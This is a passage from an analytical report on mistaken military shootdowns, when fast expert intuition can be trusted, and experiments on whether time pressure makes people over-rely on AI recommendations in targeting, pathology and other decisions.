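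Lost or ineffective contact with other people also recurs. The Patriot crew had a poor link to headquarters because its radios were still in transit, the Iranian operator got no reply, and the Gettysburg's team did not correct their captain. Supplying equipment would address the Patriot crew's problem, but a crew that keeps quiet needs a reason to speak. Stress could help explain the silence on the Gettysburg, given the evidence that junior aircrew hesitate to question a captain in an emergency, but it cannot explain the missing radios.

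One way to judge how much stress mattered is to imagine the same people calm. A calm crew would probably still have shot down the Tornado, unless calmness had led them to wait, against their training. The Iranian unit would still have been misaligned, but a calmer operator might have obeyed the rule not to fire without an answer. On the Gettysburg, a calmer team might have asked whether every fighter had landed. Stress could therefore have mattered most where someone had to question a label or wait for an answer. The inquiries show that people failed to do these things, but not that stress was the reason.

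### A friendly-fire case from the 2026 Iran war

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued on 2 March, within a day of the incident. All six crew members ejected safely. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, so the defenders had reason to expect hostile aircraft.

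The statement establishes that the shootdown was a mistake but does not explain the decision to fire or specify whether the missiles came from the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed people as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was believed to be responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment during the investigation. If so, a pilot made the decision in a cockpit, with different information from that available to a crew at a radar console. Until investigators establish who fired and what they saw, the case is not evidence for or against any explanation based on stress.

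Findings in such cases tend to come slowly. Britain published its summary on the Tornado almost 14 months after the loss. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes much of the delay to a study of the aircraft's IFF system and to difficulty getting usable technical data from the United States.

### Why the cases cannot give an error rate

Navies and air forces investigate mistaken shootdowns, but they seldom investigate a crew that suspected an airliner was hostile, took another look and let it pass. The published cases are therefore a sample of failures, and cannot show how often crews fail or whether they fail more often under stress.

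Inquiries into mistaken shootdowns cannot show on their own whether mistakes are more likely under stress, because the answer also depends on the encounters that nobody investigated. Suppose crews met 1,000 friendly or civilian aircraft and mistakenly shot down ten, nine of them while under severe stress. If 900 of the encounters were severely stressful, crews made nine mistakes in 900 stressful encounters and one in 100 calm ones, an error rate of 1% in both. If only 500 were severely stressful, the error rate was 1.8% in stressful encounters and 0.2% in calm ones, a ninefold difference.

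A false-alarm rate needs a count of the harmless aircraft that crews considered, including those they cleared in a few seconds and forgot. The more than 200 Houthi attacks cannot supply that count because they were real threats, though they would help estimate how often crews stopped or missed one.

Whether a mistaken decision to fire becomes known as a shootdown also depends on luck. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, but a technical malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider. The decision was as wrong as if the missiles had hit, but a list of aircraft lost to friendly fire would leave it out.

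Correct decisions to hold fire usually become known only when they happen close to a mistaken shootdown. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly fighter but did not fire at it. Investigators know about the four flights that left Tehran before Flight 752 for a similar reason. The same is true of the 1988 decision by the captain of USS Sides that Flight 655 was no threat to his ship. These are the most informative comparisons available because the conditions were so similar, but they are not a fair sample of decisions to hold fire because they leave out crews who never came near a mistaken shootdown.

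The choice of cases also affects which causes seem important. Investigators can find a missing code or a misaligned radar months later, but they have no record of a racing heart unless someone was measuring it at the time. They also look for faults that a military can repair or people it can discipline. They may therefore understate stress, while commentators who assume from the start that the crew panicked may overstate it.

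To estimate an error rate, a navy would have to record every harmless contact that a crew labelled unknown or hostile, what the crew did next and how they eventually identified it. It would also have to record the conditions, including how long the crew had to decide, any incoming fire and the state of the identification equipment. Researchers could then compare similar contacts with and without each condition to see whether mistakes became more common. But the crews facing the most danger might also have the worst equipment or the least rest, so researchers would have to separate those influences before attributing the difference to stress.

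## When fast expert recognition can be trusted

Researchers in naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions, have mostly looked at fast decisions that went right, whereas inquiries into mistaken shootdowns deal with ones that went wrong. The field grew partly out of the Vincennes shootdown. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how 30 researchers who had studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others met in 1989, in the wake of the shootdown, to compare their findings.

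If an expert can judge a situation correctly in seconds, an approval given within a minute may be sound. Whether a supervisor can do this depends on what they have had a chance to learn from experience.

### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer first described the whole incident without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked about each point where the officer could have acted differently. The researchers had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options.

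Most commanders said they had not compared options. In 127 of the 156 decisions, they recognised a familiar type of situation, or in three cases a particular past event, and did what it called for. They compared options in 18 cases and had to invent a response in 11. About four in five decisions took less than a minute.

The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision, in which an expert recognises a familiar type of situation and acts on the first workable option. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) sets out the steps. When experts recognise a situation, they also know which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals make sense and what people typically do. They may then imagine carrying out the typical action. They act if they foresee no problem, adjust the plan if they find a flaw, and consider the next most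 typical action if they cannot fix the flaw. When events contradict their expectations, they reconsider what kind of situation they are in.

An expert who stops at the first workable option can miss a better one, and can be wrong about what will work. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. He considered the standard harness but decided that turning her over to fit it would be too dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it, and chose a belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made for people in heavy coats, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised afterwards that a rope would have been better.

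In another case, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire. The water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers inferred that he had noticed this fire didn't match the ones he knew.

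Of the model's two safeguards, only checking expectations can reveal that the expert has misunderstood the situation. Imagining an action tests whether it will work. A captain who mistakes an airliner for an F-14 will find nothing wrong with the plan when he imagines firing at it. The captain of the Vincennes noticed one failed expectation, the lack of radar emissions, but false reports that the aircraft was descending then matched what he would have expected of an attacker.

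### What Aegis officers reported

In 1996, Kaempf, Klein, Thordsen and Wolf published a study of decisions by officers on Aegis cruisers, mostly in real encounters with potentially hostile forces. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) appears to describe the same interviews. The 1993 paper covers 31 experienced personnel, 14 incidents and 183 decisions, 103 of which were about what was happening. The table gives the results of the 1996 study as Klein reports them.

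| Question | How officers answered it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? (103 decisions) | Matched its features to a familiar type | 87% |
| | Built a story to explain the evidence | 12% |
| What should we do? (78 decisions) | Took an option without deliberate evaluation | 78% |
| | Imagined one option through | 18% |
| | Compared options | 4% |

The earlier paper puts comparisons at 5%. Either figure means only three or four decisions.

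Officers built stories when the features did not fit together. In one incident, they explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic course by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Such stories were rare, but Klein considers them the key part of the decision in several incidents.

Calling the officers experts may also overstate how much they had to decide. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes commanders as choosing 94% of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement. If so, the Navy had worked out most responses in advance, and the officer's main job was to identify the situation. A mistaken identification would then lead quickly to the wrong prepared response.

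These interviews took place after the events, so they are limited evidence of how people made their decisions. Kahneman and Klein accept that people cannot reliably explain why they made a decision, so interviewers have to infer the process from the answers. An officer who briefly weighed two options may not remember doing so, and knowing how an encounter ended may make the first reading of it seem more obvious than it was. In the fire study, interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and the researchers did not formally check whether different coders agreed. However, they looked for deliberation first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, which supports their result.

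Researchers have since tried to rely less on memory. Cohen Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted commanders from six British fire services with head-mounted cameras at 33 incidents. Independent coders analysed the footage, and the researchers also used it to help the commanders recall what happened.

A more serious limit is that these shares describe how people decided without measuring how often they were right. An officer who wrongly matches an airliner's features to those of an attacking fighter would still count as having decided by matching features. The fire researchers explicitly did not consider whether decisions were correct.

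### The case for expert speed

The practical argument for recognition is that the expert always has a plausible action ready and can use any remaining time to improve it. A commander who is still comparing options when the decision window closes has no answer. In simulations, decision-makers who tried to weigh everything under a severe deadline did worst.

Fast recognition works only if the first idea is usually good. Klein and three colleagues tested this with 16 chess players, from mediocre to very strong, who thought aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) worth playing. Of the players' 64 first ideas, 41 (64%) were among those 20 moves. Experience had greatly improved their first ideas, but more than a third were still moves the grandmasters had not judged worth playing.

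Strong players also coped well with time pressure. In another experiment, middling players' blunder rate rose from 11% in games at about 2.6 minutes a move to 25% in games at about six seconds a move. Experts' rate stayed at 7% or 8%. If the same is true of air-defence crews, a short deadline should impair inexperienced officers' decisions most, and a navy would gain more from training than from a few extra seconds.

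Klein also cites a Navy experiment in which some officers were trained to scan and review every item of evidence before deciding. They did worse than officers who looked only at what they needed, in any order. So requiring a fuller review can make decisions worse if it forces experts to abandon a method that works.

Klein thinks recognition suits decisions with short deadlines, changing conditions, unclear goals and experienced decision-makers. He thinks comparing options is better for people who have time, lack experience, need the best answer or have to justify their choice to others. These criteria can support either method for a weapons supervisor, who may have a short deadline but later have to give reasons for the attack. When a strike is planned with 72 hours of lead time, speed is no longer a reason to rely on recognition.

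### The reply from heuristics and biases

Researchers on heuristics and biases study the mental shortcuts that people use and the systematic errors that follow. They doubt expert intuition partly because confident judgments can fail when checked against outcomes. In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he understood each one and could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt confident about individual candidates after learning this.

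Grove and colleagues later combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared professional judgement with a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in eight, and there was no difference in the remaining 65.

Inconsistency explains part of the gap. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models added no knowledge, but they applied the same weights every time. A supervisor who would approve an attack in the morning and refuse an identical one at night is inconsistent in the same way.

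People also accept appealing first answers without checking them, even when checking would be easy. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but about half the students at leading American universities, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, answer ten cents.

Kahneman and Klein point out that naturalistic researchers and their critics judge expertise by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and then learn from the best of them. Their critics compare experts with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. An Aegis officer could be the best on the ship and still perform worse than a simple checklist. Nobody can tell from the interviews whether this is the case, because the interviewers did not score the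 officers' decisions.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they both adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. So the expert needs something to recognise and a chance to learn it.

First, the situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what is there or what happens next. Intensive care nurses can often tell that a newborn has a serious infection before the blood test is positive, because sick infants show regular signs, even if the nurses cannot at first say what they are. Stock traders have no comparable signs, since any public clue to a share's future price has already changed the price. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as uncertain activities that people can still become skilled at,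 because good moves raise the chance of success.

Second, the person needs long practice with feedback that is quick and clear. Suppose that a cue is right 80% of the time. If an officer learns the truth in n cases, their estimate of how reliable the cue is will have a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/n).

Suppose a cue is right 80% of the time. An officer who sees 400 cases and learns the truth in all of them can estimate the cue's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points. If the officer learns the truth in only 16 of the 400, their service record would show the same experience, but the standard error would be ten points. They could then easily believe that the cue is right anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time.

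Misleading feedback is worse than little feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

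When the conditions for reliable intuition are missing, experts cannot compensate by trusting only the judgements they feel sure of. Correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, and confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, even when its quality is poor. Kahneman and Klein warn that people tend to become overconfident when evidence is weak and repetitive, and then present their views too assertively to others. A crew in which several operators repeat one mistaken label closely fits this description. A supervisor should therefore ask how often a colleague has been able to check such judgements, and give less weight to how certain the colleague sounds.

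Skill in one part of a job does not guarantee skill in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have mixed abilities like this, and that neither the professionals nor their observers can easily see where the real skill ends.

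### How each side reads failures under stress

The two schools can draw different lessons from the same mistakes. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993), an early collection of naturalistic research, includes a chapter in which Marvin Cohen challenges the practice of explaining errors as biases. On a naturalistic reading, recognition generally works, but it fails when people lack relevant experience or receive bad information. Stress makes failure more likely by disrupting what they take in and remember. Morrison and colleagues report that experienced officers in simulations sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or an approaching one as moving away. On this reading, an officer who then matched those wrong features to an attack would have reasoned normally from a false memory, and the remedy would be a better display.

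Critics from the heuristics and biases tradition would say that recognition itself contributes to mistakes. The first pattern that comes to mind affects how the officer treats everything afterwards, and correcting it takes a deliberate check. Kahneman and Klein note that people monitor their own thinking less well when they are also doing other demanding work. Acute stress somewhat impairs working memory, which such a check depends on. Stress could therefore leave the officer's quick first answer intact but weaken the check that would catch a mistake in it.

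Giving a crew accurate, easily readable information would test the two explanations. If the errors disappeared, that would support the naturalistic explanation. If the crew still explained away contrary evidence, the critics would be right to blame biased thinking. The Army analysts who became more confident after reading mixed reports support the critics' view, because they were calm and had the contrary evidence in front of them. The Tornado shootdown fits the naturalistic explanation better, because the crew had almost no contrary evidence to overlook. The Vincennes case fits both, because the ship's displays were poor but the captain's adviser also failed to check his own display.

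Kahneman and Klein agree on at least one remedy, a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member spends two minutes writing down why. That is too slow during an attack, but a crew could do it before a patrol by imagining that they have just shot down an airliner and writing down what misled them.

### An air-defence officer judging a radar track

Air-defence officers have fairly good cues for identifying ordinary air traffic. Airliners tend to follow airways, climb and descend in regular ways, and send civil transponder codes. Officers see many such flights and can often confirm what they were, so they have a good chance of learning to recognise them.

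Recognising an attack is much harder because few officers have seen many real ones, and an attacker can deliberately send a civil code or fly like an airliner. The best cues for clearing harmless aircraft are therefore the ones an enemy has most reason to imitate. Reliable cues can also become unreliable when a ship moves to another region or the enemy changes tactics.

Feedback is also poor. When an unidentified aircraft turns away, the crew may never learn whether it was a threat. If the crew destroys it over the sea, there may be no wreck to examine. Experience can even mislead, as it may have done before the loss of Flight 655. The officers had learned, correctly, that most of the aircraft American ships had recently challenged were military, but they had hardly any practice in recognising an airliner among them. Simulators can fill the gap if each exercise ends by revealing what the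 aircraft was, but the Navy scenarios in which most aircraft flew away did not do this.

Officers also differ in how much of the evidence they see. A console operator can read speed and altitude, while a captain may hear only "possible F-14". The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol that already meant "missile". Klein describes veteran controllers who had once marked radar contacts by hand with grease pencils and felt they had understood the air picture better then than in later jobs, where computers tagged the aircraft for them. They may have been nostalgic, but it is reasonable to expect people to learn less about cues they no longer handle.

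An experienced officer's quick judgement that a contact is a routine flight therefore deserves considerable trust, as does their practised handling of a weapon. Their quick judgement that an ambiguous aircraft intends to attack deserves much less, even though they make both judgements with equal confidence.

### An analyst judging video

Video analysts do two tasks that look similar. They identify objects, such as a tank or a missile launcher, from their shape, size and movement. They also judge what people are doing and why, for example whether a man loading a truck is a fighter or a trader.

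Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by whether their experienced members performed well. Photo interpreters were among those who performed well, and intelligence analysts were among those who performed poorly. Shanteau also found that people do better with things that stay still than with things that change. These results are a reason to trust an analyst who identifies a parked launcher more than one who infers a hostile plan from an hour of movement, though neither group was judging live video.

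Analysts also get better feedback on identifying vehicles than on judging intentions. A trainer can show an analyst a thousand vehicles of known type and correct each mistake immediately, which is harder to do with intentions. After a strike, the camera may show that a building has collapsed without showing who was inside, so the analyst learns that the weapon worked but not whether the target was right.

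An organisation can make this worse through its record-keeping. If it counts everyone killed in a strike as a fighter until someone proves otherwise, its analysts will appear to be right nearly every time because, like the typhoid doctor, they produce the evidence that seems to confirm their judgements.

Unlike a ship's captain, the analyst sees the raw picture, which gives them a chance to notice something that does not fit. They can still miss it, as the military observers missed a suspicious package on surveillance video.

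### A supervisor judging a machine's nomination

When software proposes a target, it has already classified the object as a threat, and the supervisor's task becomes judging whether that classification is correct. Twenty years of experience recognising tanks will help only if the supervisor sees the image and has time to examine it.

Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, 900 correct and 100 wrong, and the supervisor approves 90% of the correct ones. Here d′ measures how well the supervisor tells correct nominations from wrong ones.

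| Supervisor's d′ | Wrong nominations approved | Share of approved attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 61 | 7% |
| 2 | 24 | 3% |

A supervisor who sees only a label and a location is in the first row. If they refuse 100 nominations on instinct, on average they will refuse correct and wrong ones at the same rate, so the attacks they approve will be wrong as often as if they had approved everything. To do better, they need evidence that the software lacked or misread, such as a second sensor, the date of the record behind the nomination or a clear view of the site. In the American strike on a girls' school, the fence between the school and the military base was a valid cue, but it could help only someone who saw it and compared it with the old record.

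Software may make the same mistakes repeatedly, such as confusing one kind of truck with a launcher, and a supervisor could learn to recognise them. But an update can remove those mistakes and introduce others, so the supervisor's sense of when to doubt the software may become outdated without warning.

Supervisors may also rarely find out that they were wrong. Suppose a supervisor has approved 500 nominations, 10% of them were mistaken, and each mistake has a 4% chance of coming to light. The supervisor would have approved 50 mistaken attacks but, on average, heard of only two. From their own experience, they would put the error rate at 0.4%.

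Despite such problems, Kahneman and Klein think algorithms clearly do better than people when cues are weak, because algorithms are consistent, and when cues are nearly perfect, because people have lapses of attention. They do not conclude that people should overrule algorithms more often, and overruling good software on a hunch can add mistakes. They still want people to supervise algorithms by watching how well the software performs and whether conditions have changed. Someone can do that by reviewing many cases afterwards, but not by looking at a single nomination for a few seconds.

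An organisation could give supervisors some of the missing practice by using recorded nominations that it already knows to be correct or incorrect. Supervisors would see the same evidence for the same length of time as in real work, approve or refuse each nomination, and immediately learn whether they were right. After a few hundred cases, the organisation could calculate each supervisor's d′ and find out whether their refusals were catching mistakes.

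## What happens when a machine recommends and time is short

A supervisor who reviews target nominations from software can catch its mistakes only by knowing when to disagree with it. Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when the person could have known it was wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Researchers have measured both errors, sometimes with military volunteers, and several have shortened the deadline to test whether time pressure makes people follow the machine more.

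Measuring over-reliance requires comparing how often people follow wrong advice with how often they make the same mistake alone, because they would have made some of those mistakes anyway. Suppose officers attack a harmless target in 10% of cases when they decide alone and in 25% when software recommends the attack. The advice adds 15 percentage points. If a shorter deadline raises the two figures to 20% and 35%, it causes more wrong attacks, but the advice still adds 15 points, so the deadline has not made the officers more reliant on it.

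### The Belgian drone experiment

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each played a drone operator who had to decide whether to attack. In some scenarios, the attack was clearly justified and put no civilians at risk. In others, there were no enemies, or the risk to civilians and infrastructure outweighed the military benefit. In the remaining "moral" scenarios, attacking offered a military advantage but put civilians or infrastructure at high risk, while holding back could lead to losses among allied troops.

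Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the blocks of scenarios and four seconds in the rest. If they ran out of time, the next scenario began. They worked both with and without an AI, whose recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario but before they answered. After each answer they saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

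Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified scenarios, 1.8% of the clearly unjustified ones and 60.3% of the moral ones. The paper reports no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates, but small effects on how responsible participants felt.

| Comparison | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
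| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

On the 200-point scale, the AI lowered responsibility ratings by about 3% of the scale's range, and the shorter deadline lowered them by about 1%. The deadline had a slightly larger effect in moral scenarios, where ratings fell from 73.8 to 70.3. Participants still felt largely responsible in every condition.

Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings under the short deadline as evidence that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. This goes beyond their data because the averages for the two deadlines include scenarios without AI advice. People may also feel less responsible for a rushed decision because they had less chance to think about it.

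The attack rates also do not show whether participants relied too much on the AI. Suppose participants would attack in 60% of the moral scenarios without AI advice. If the AI recommended an attack in half of the scenarios and restraint in the other half, and each recommendation shifted the attack rate by 20 percentage points, participants would attack in 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. The average would still be 60%. To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know how often participants followed wrong recommendations.

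The experiment was also small. The paper's statistics imply that the analysis of attack rates covered about 28 people and the analysis of responsibility 34. Each participant saw about 15 scenarios of each type for each combination of deadline and advice, so one different decision would change their attack rate in that condition by almost seven percentage points.

### A follow-up with wrong advice

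A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, addresses over-reliance more directly. Cadets and officers again played drone operators under two levels of time pressure, but some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. The shorter deadline did not increase this effect or significantly change moral decisions on its own. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI made a mistake.

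These participants over-relied on the AI, but haste does not seem to have been the reason. Supervisors might still do better with more time. If the long limit was again 15 seconds, the study compared two short decision windows, neither long enough to check a second sensor or call a colleague, as someone with ten minutes could.

The preprint and the earlier paper should not count as two independent results, because they may share some or all of their participants. Both studied military cadets and officers, and the preprint's supplement describes 15 scenarios of each type, the same number as in the earlier paper. The preprint has no known journal version.

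The supplement also explains how the researchers chose the moral scenarios. Five expert officers sorted 128 situations and rated 55 of them as morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked. The experts chose to attack 20% of the time. If the participants in the earlier paper saw the same scenarios, they attacked about three times as often as the experts. The participants' inexperience could explain the difference, or their knowledge that nobody would die.

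### Experiments in which a deadline changed the use of advice

The clearest opposing evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues describe. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendations. They caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

A 2022 baggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey is evidence that haste harms screening, but not that it makes people rely too much on a machine. Participants inspected X-ray images for nine or 4.5 seconds, with or without an automated aid. According to Salatino and colleagues, time pressure affected performance whether or not people had the aid, and participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment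 as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Both descriptions could be correct if participants followed many wrong recommendations overall, but fewer at 4.5 seconds than at nine.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from a working AI that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

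The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's prediction and F the final estimate, the weight on the advice is

w = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw a prediction of 40% and settled on 30% would have a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically reliable increase.

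In 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it (about 7% each), an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, moved to the wrong side along with the AI. The study therefore does not show that the countdown made experts follow the AI's mistakes more often. In those cases the average final error was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points, compared with 19), but averages from so few cases are uncertain.

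Giving advice more weight can also be sensible when time is short. If a person's typical error is h, the machine's is m, and the errors are independent and have no consistent direction, the best weight on the machine's estimate is

h² / (h² + m²).

When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI's typical error were 14 points, a figure assumed for illustration, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.48 to 0.54, so the experts' shift could have been about right. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, so the AI made them more accurate overall even though it misled them in some cases.

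The weight is also an imperfect measure of trust. An expert who moves from 20% to 15% after the AI predicts 40% gets a weight of about 0.17, despite moving away from the advice. A countdown that makes estimates less consistent could therefore raise the average weight without making anyone trust the AI more. A separate analysis that accounted for direction also found that the weight on the AI rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. But if the countdown made the first estimates less reliable, that could also have reduced their apparent influence and increased the AI's.

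### Why the results conflict

#### Which answer comes first

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments that help reconcile these findings. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task. When the prediction was wrong, people with less time stayed closer to it. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation only after they had reached their own decision, and those with less time were less likely to accept it.

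Across these studies, people under time pressure tend to keep whichever answer they had first. A short deadline should therefore increase over-reliance when the machine's recommendation comes first, and reduce it when people have already made up their minds. In the Belgian experiment, participants received the advice after reviewing the scenario, so many may already have been close to a decision. The operators of unmanned vehicles had to accept or reject a recommendation, and the pathologists saw the AI's prediction beside the image, which may be why time pressure affected these two groups more.

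Target nominations usually put the supervisor in the more dangerous position of seeing the software's recommendation before making a judgment, as happened with Patriot in 2003. Supervisors could be asked for their own answer first, but Mastrianni and colleagues cite evidence that this can make people accept less advice, whether or not it is correct. It can also be slower under time pressure. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster, with similar accuracy.

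Advice that comes late can still help experts who are short of time. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 trauma clinicians from six health systems to decide quickly whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with an AI's summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not reliably improve their decisions. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view, and some used it to check their reasoning. The experiment did not compare deadlines, so it shows only that advice can help under time pressure.

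#### How easy the error is to see

Whether a deadline matters should also depend on how obviously wrong the advice is. The drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that wrong advice moves the starting point 0.5 towards the wrong answer, and that a shorter deadline lowers the threshold from 2 to 1. The table shows how many percentage points the advice adds to the error rate a person would have alone.

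| How easy the machine's error is to see | Rate of evidence, v | Added errors, long limit | Added errors, short limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | 9 points | 28 points |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 1 point | 17 points |
| Easy | 3 | almost none | 5 points |

If the machine's errors are obvious, even halving the threshold has only a small effect, which an experiment of modest size could miss. This may partly explain why the deadline made no difference in *Split-Second Decisions*. However, the model predicts almost no over-reliance on obvious errors under the longer limit, and the cadets and officers showed some.

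A supervisor will often face errors that are harder to see than a recommendation to bomb an empty field. For example, software might label a school as a barracks based on an old record, and checking the label may take longer than the time available for the whole decision.

#### How hard the task is for the person

A deadline does little harm to someone who can finish the task well before it. Four seconds may be enough to see that a scenario contains no enemies, but not to weigh a risk to civilians against a risk to allied troops. Twelve seconds may be too short to compare several vehicles. The number of seconds is therefore a poor measure of time pressure unless researchers also know how long people normally need for the task.

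Experience may also help, since more experienced pathologists gave the AI's predictions less weight. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI gave its predictions more weight, so a supervisor's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is not a sign that they checked it independently.

#### How many mistakes the experimenters could observe

An experiment needs many wrong recommendations to show that a deadline makes no difference. In the pathology study, experts erred along with the AI in 19 of 280 assessments with a deadline and 19 of 280 without one. If we treat the assessments as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about four percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a rise in these errors from 7% to 11%, which would be serious in a targeting cell.

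These studies suggest that people are more likely to rely too heavily on a machine under a short deadline when it answers first and its mistakes are hard to spot, but they don't support a general rule that people in a hurry follow a machine's recommendation.

### When more is at stake

Supervisors might check a machine more carefully if a mistake could kill someone. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether higher stakes have this effect, using 52 online volunteers and no deadline. The volunteers diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of invented creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and the other that it was life-threatening. The first group could lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy, while the second was offered £4.50 and had to meet a stricter standard to keep it.

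With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer to decide than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate. It also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When participants' first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the typical low-stakes participant kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the typical high-stakes participant. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

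Johnson's analysis of decision times suggests that the extra effort was wasted. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer that the AI contradicted, with the odds multiplied by about 3.1 for each standard deviation of extra decision time. In the high-stakes group, the estimates combine to a factor of about 1 (3.1 × 0.32), so taking longer made no difference. These figures don't support Johnson's description of this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer it deliberated.

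Both groups rated the diagnosis as equally and highly important, so the money may have mattered more than the story about a deadly disease. The risk of losing a few pounds is also a poor stand-in for the risk of killing civilians. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with an AI as a second opinion, and varied rewards, penalties and a time limit. These had less consistent effects on how people used the advice. A commander therefore cannot assume that telling supervisors that lives depend on their answer will, by itself, make them better at catching errors.

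### Responsibility when only one option is left

How responsible people feel matters for approvals if those who can blame a machine take less care. The Australian Army Research Centre describes this worry and a longer-term one, that soldiers who leave moral decisions to software will lose the ability to make them. The Belgian results support only the first step of the argument about blame, because people felt less responsible with AI advice but the paper reported no change in attack rates.

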